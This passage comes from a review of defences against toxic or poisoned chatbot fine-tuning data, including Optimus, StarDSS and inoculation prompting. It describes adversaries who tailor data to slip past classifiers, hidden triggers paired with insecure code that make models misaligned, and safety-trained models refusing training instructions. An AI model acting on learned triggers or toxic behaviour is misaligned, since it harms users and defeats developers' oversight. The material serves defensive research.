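The claim holds for ignored distress and nearly holds for stereotypes, since the clean rate was 13.1%. It fails for agreement, where the chatbot's rate of 46% was much closer to the 59.6% rate without a defense than to the clean rate. Even with a recall of 45%, its rate was more than twice the clean rate.

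Agreement was the largest of the three groups, so missing it left more toxic pairs in the data than missing either of the others would have. Missing agreement is also a serious weakness for anyone training on forum conversations, where people often agree with offensive comments.

The classifier's misses seem to do less damage when they are spread across all kinds of toxicity. In another test, an adversary altered the toxic pairs to mislead the classifier, which cut its overall recall by 52%, but Optimus still reduced the toxicity rate to 7.9%. The classifier probably still caught some examples of each kind, which DPO could generalise from.

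The overall rates also don't show how the chatbot treats people in distress. With Perspective or OpenAI's service as the classifier, a chatbot trained with the full method still gave toxic replies to between 14% and 21% of the contexts that test whether it ignores distress.

All these rates are probably too low, because the classifier used to evaluate the chatbots caught only about 60% of toxic replies. For some tests, the team also retrained it with examples of the individually written safe replies. This was reasonable, since the classifier might otherwise have mislabelled replies in an unfamiliar style, but the retraining could also make it miss harmful replies in the same gentle tone. Human judges would have been more reliable, especially about distress.

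### Where Optimus can be trusted

Optimus relies on a trusted base model and, if the developer wants individually written replies, on a second trusted model to write them. Anyone who controls the contexts can attack the second model. In tests by Cheruvu and colleagues, about 11% of the hostile contexts led this model to write a toxic "safe" reply. The finished chatbot then gave toxic replies to 17.3% of toxic contexts, compared with 50.1% without Optimus. Using the fixed sentence as the reply avoids the problem because no model has to read the context.

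The method's assumptions hold best when contamination is incidental or the supplier is merely careless, because nobody has written the conversations to exploit the method. Even then, the developer has to check that the classifier recognises agreement with toxic remarks. A malicious supplier or the publisher of a poisoned dataset can fill the data with whatever kind of toxicity the classifier misses, so the average results are a poor guide to how well the method works against them. A forum poster can try the same thing but has less control over how much of that toxicity reaches the dataset.

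For online learning, the team repeated Weeks and colleagues' experiments on the small DD-BART chatbot, with toxic turns adapted to get past a filter. With Optimus, toxic replies to toxic contexts fell from 54.8% to 0.6%, compared with 18.1% for the best filter from the earlier study. The share of contexts in which a trigger worked fell from 62.2% to 0.04%.

However, this test covered a single update to a chatbot that was clean to begin with. To keep that advantage in later updates, a developer can start each one from the original base model and train on all the accumulated conversations, which takes more computing time.

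### Judging a reply piece by piece

A long reply can be mostly harmless and still contain one cruel sentence. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, introduced StarDSS, which gives different weights to different parts of a reply. A guardrail model, a classifier that judges whether a conversation is safe, rereads the reply after every few words. It gives each new piece $k$ a score $s_k$ from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), based on everything up to that point. For each token in the piece, training then minimises

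$$s_k \, L_{\text{learn}} + (1 - s_k)\, \lambda \, L_{\text{stay}}$$

$L_{\text{learn}}$ is the usual penalty for giving the token a low probability. $L_{\text{stay}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and $\lambda$ scales that term. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a piece that scores 0.9 has a weight of 0.9 on $L_{\text{learn}}$ and 0.05 on $L_{\text{stay}}$. For a piece that scores 0.1, the weights are 0.1 and 0.45.

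In one test of StarDSS, a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters was fine-tuned only on harmful answers, then given harmful requests. GPT-4o judged 3% of its replies safe after ordinary fine-tuning, 79% after filtering and 89% with StarDSS, compared with 90% for the original model. StarDSS didn't lower the model's score on a broad knowledge test. With a guardrail that missed more harmful text, the safety score fell by 23 percentage points for filtering but only 4 for StarDSS.

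StarDSS had a smaller advantage over filtering in a more ordinary case, where harmful answers made up a small part of the data and the developer added an equal number of safe examples. With StarDSS, 97.5% of replies were safe, compared with 94.2% with filtering and 89.5% with the added safe examples alone.

Peng and colleagues also prove that the finished model's rate of harmful replies can't exceed the original model's rate plus two terms, one for how far the model has moved and one for the guardrail's worst miss rate. The limit is useful when the guardrail is good. If the guardrail misses 80% of callous replies, the limit is at least 80%, which is almost no use to the developer.

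### When a rival runs the test

Cheruvu and colleagues tested StarDSS on their own subtler category and got a toxicity rate of 54.3%, barely better than no defence. Training failed completely in one trial. Even when it worked, perplexity was about 229, compared with roughly 6 for Optimus. They blame a Llama 3 guardrail that scored the toxic passages poorly, and suspect that the two parts of the training objective conflicted.

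This is weak evidence that StarDSS is a bad method. The team that ran the test had a competing defence to promote, and it chose the dataset, the guardrail and the classifier used to score the results. It used the recommended settings, but those came from experiments on harmful requests. A perplexity of 229 also suggests that the training had broken down. Peng and colleagues had got better results from filtering with a different guardrail, Granite Guardian, which the Optimus team doesn't report trying.

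The same caution applies to the StarDSS paper's comparisons. In one, an older defence called Vaccine scored 0.09% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25%. That also looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the method. A reliable comparison would need independent researchers to tune each defence for the same data and judge the results with a classifier that none of the competing teams had built.

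Like the upper limit, the failure suggests that StarDSS needs a guardrail that recognises the kind of toxicity in the data. StarDSS is a reasonable choice for a downloaded or purchased dataset that may contain openly harmful answers, even if a trigger accompanies them, but a poor one for forum conversations full of agreement and callousness unless the developer has tested the guardrail on those. In online learning, the developer should compare each update with the original trusted model, because staying close to the previous version would preserve anything toxic it had already learned.

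### Asking for the insult during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the toxic replies in the data but changes their context. In Ana's conversation, the developer adds an instruction to write a mean reply and trains the model on Ben's insult as before. Because the insult now follows the instruction, training on it is less likely to make the model mean in general. After training, the developer removes the instruction.

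Two teams published the idea in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give a rough formula for how much an unwanted trait increases when the instruction is absent:

$$\text{increase} \approx k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{instruction}})$$

$T_{\text{data}}$ is the level of the trait in the training replies, and $T_{\text{instruction}}$ is the level that the instruction already produces in the untrained model. The factor $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary conversation, and it was close to 1 in a small test. Suppose replies in the data average 0.36 on a harassment scale from 0 to 1. Training adds about 0.06 if the instruction already makes the untrained model score 0.30, but about 0.31 if a weak instruction makes it score 0.05.

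The team tested this on real forum data by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 replies from Reddit's Change My View community, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of five instructions gave the finished model a lower harassment score than a simpler method that adds a safety instruction only after training. Strong wording worked better than mild wording. The instruction that failed asked for a response that would trigger a moderation tool, and the model may not have associated that request with rudeness.

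Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, showed that the method can work against a trigger the developer doesn't know. Half of their 12,000 training examples contained a trigger and insecure code, which would normally make the model misaligned whenever the trigger appeared. An instruction saying that the assistant was malicious only when the user's message contained "an unusual token" largely prevented this. Calling the assistant malicious without mentioning a trigger didn't help much, so the developer still has to suspect that there is one.

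The developer also doesn't have to find the toxic pairs, because they can add the instruction to every example. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks when they added it to clean data, although the model trained on Reddit became worse at following instructions in general.

Inoculation prompting has several weaknesses for chatbots:

- The developer has to know what to ask for. An instruction to be mean may not prevent a model from learning to ignore distress politely.
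- The model has to comply. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, found that their instructions often failed to bring out harmful behaviour, possibly because safety-trained models refused.
- The protection may fade. In early tests on the Reddit data, longer training seemed to make it less effective.
- The behaviour can come back. Tan and colleagues found that some instructions still made their models misaligned, including ones they hadn't used in training.

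The last problem persists in newer versions of the method. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used an invented token to mark unsafe examples, and found that instructions similar to those from training brought the bad behaviour back. Even telling the model that the instruction did *not* apply often had this effect. An abusive user's message might also bring the behaviour back in a chatbot if it resembles an instruction to be mean, but none of these studies tested that.

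These assumptions fit forum scrapes or data from a careless supplier, where a developer can expect insults and describe them. They are a poor fit for data from a stranger or a malicious supplier, because an adversary can choose behaviour the developer hasn't thought of. In online learning, the developer would have to update the instruction as users found new ways to be hostile.

### Using a small set of clean examples

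*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses the return of unwanted behaviour with a small set of examples that the developer is confident are clean. These examples get varied ordinary instructions, some of which explicitly reject the unwanted behaviour. All other examples get the instruction that asks for it. In the main version, the clean examples are 5% of the data but are repeated to make up 25% of the training examples. For 60,000 pairs, that means showing 45,000 other pairs once and 3,000 clean pairs five times each, and one person could read that many clean pairs.

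The team tested six combinations of a wanted trait and an unwanted one, such as flattery or dangerous medical advice, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Under ordinary instructions, the unwanted trait appeared less often than with plain inoculation prompting in every combination. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the small clean set reduced the unwanted trait about as much as having clean examples for 25% or 50% of the data without repetition.

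Treating a bad example as clean made the unwanted trait noticeably more common, while the opposite mistake did little harm. The developer can therefore use only pairs that are clearly fine, without having to find every toxic one.

The experiments didn't include insults, and the researchers built each dataset so that they knew which examples were clean. Their sorting mistakes were random, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss callous replies. They also designed the method for data in which most examples contain the unwanted trait. Data from a supplier whose workers flatter everyone fits that description better than data from an ordinary forum, where most pairs are harmless and deleting the suspect ones removes less of the data.

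Developers can use the method on any route if they can choose the clean examples without relying on a publisher's or supplier's labels. In online learning, they could use conversations written by their own staff. But if only the clean examples sound like staff, the model might learn to associate non-toxic conversation with that style, so it would be safer to include some users' conversations that the developers have chosen and checked.

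Other 2026 proposals are harder to compare. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which tests emergent misalignment rather than toxic conversation, reports that mixing in examples in which the model describes itself gives better protection. At the highest share tested, these examples increase the training data by 50%, while inoculation adds none. According to the paper, developers already use inoculation prompting in some of the most advanced deployed models.

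### Protecting the model before or after fine-tuning

Some defences change the base model before fine-tuning. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) assumes the provider never sees the customer's data and doesn't know how much of it is harmful. The provider trains the model on harmful requests and safe refusals in a way meant to survive later fine-tuning. *Antibody* (2026) uses a similar step, then gives harmful examples less weight during fine-tuning.

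Preparing the base model doesn't depend on how toxic conversations get into the data, because it happens before there is any fine-tuning data. That makes it attractive for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, but hobbyists have to rely on someone else having done it. It is also designed mainly to preserve refusals of harmful requests, so it may not stop a chatbot from learning to belittle nervous people.

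A developer can also try to repair a chatbot that has already become toxic. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a method called Antidote that removes the parameters most closely linked to harmful behaviour, and reports little loss of usefulness. Cheruvu and colleagues, who didn't test Antidote, argue instead that such repairs make models significantly less useful and fail when the examples that guide them don't cover the toxicity the chatbot has learned. If they are right about the examples, repair suits a known problem, such as insults from a particular forum, much better than an adversary's dataset whose harmful content the developer hasn't identified.
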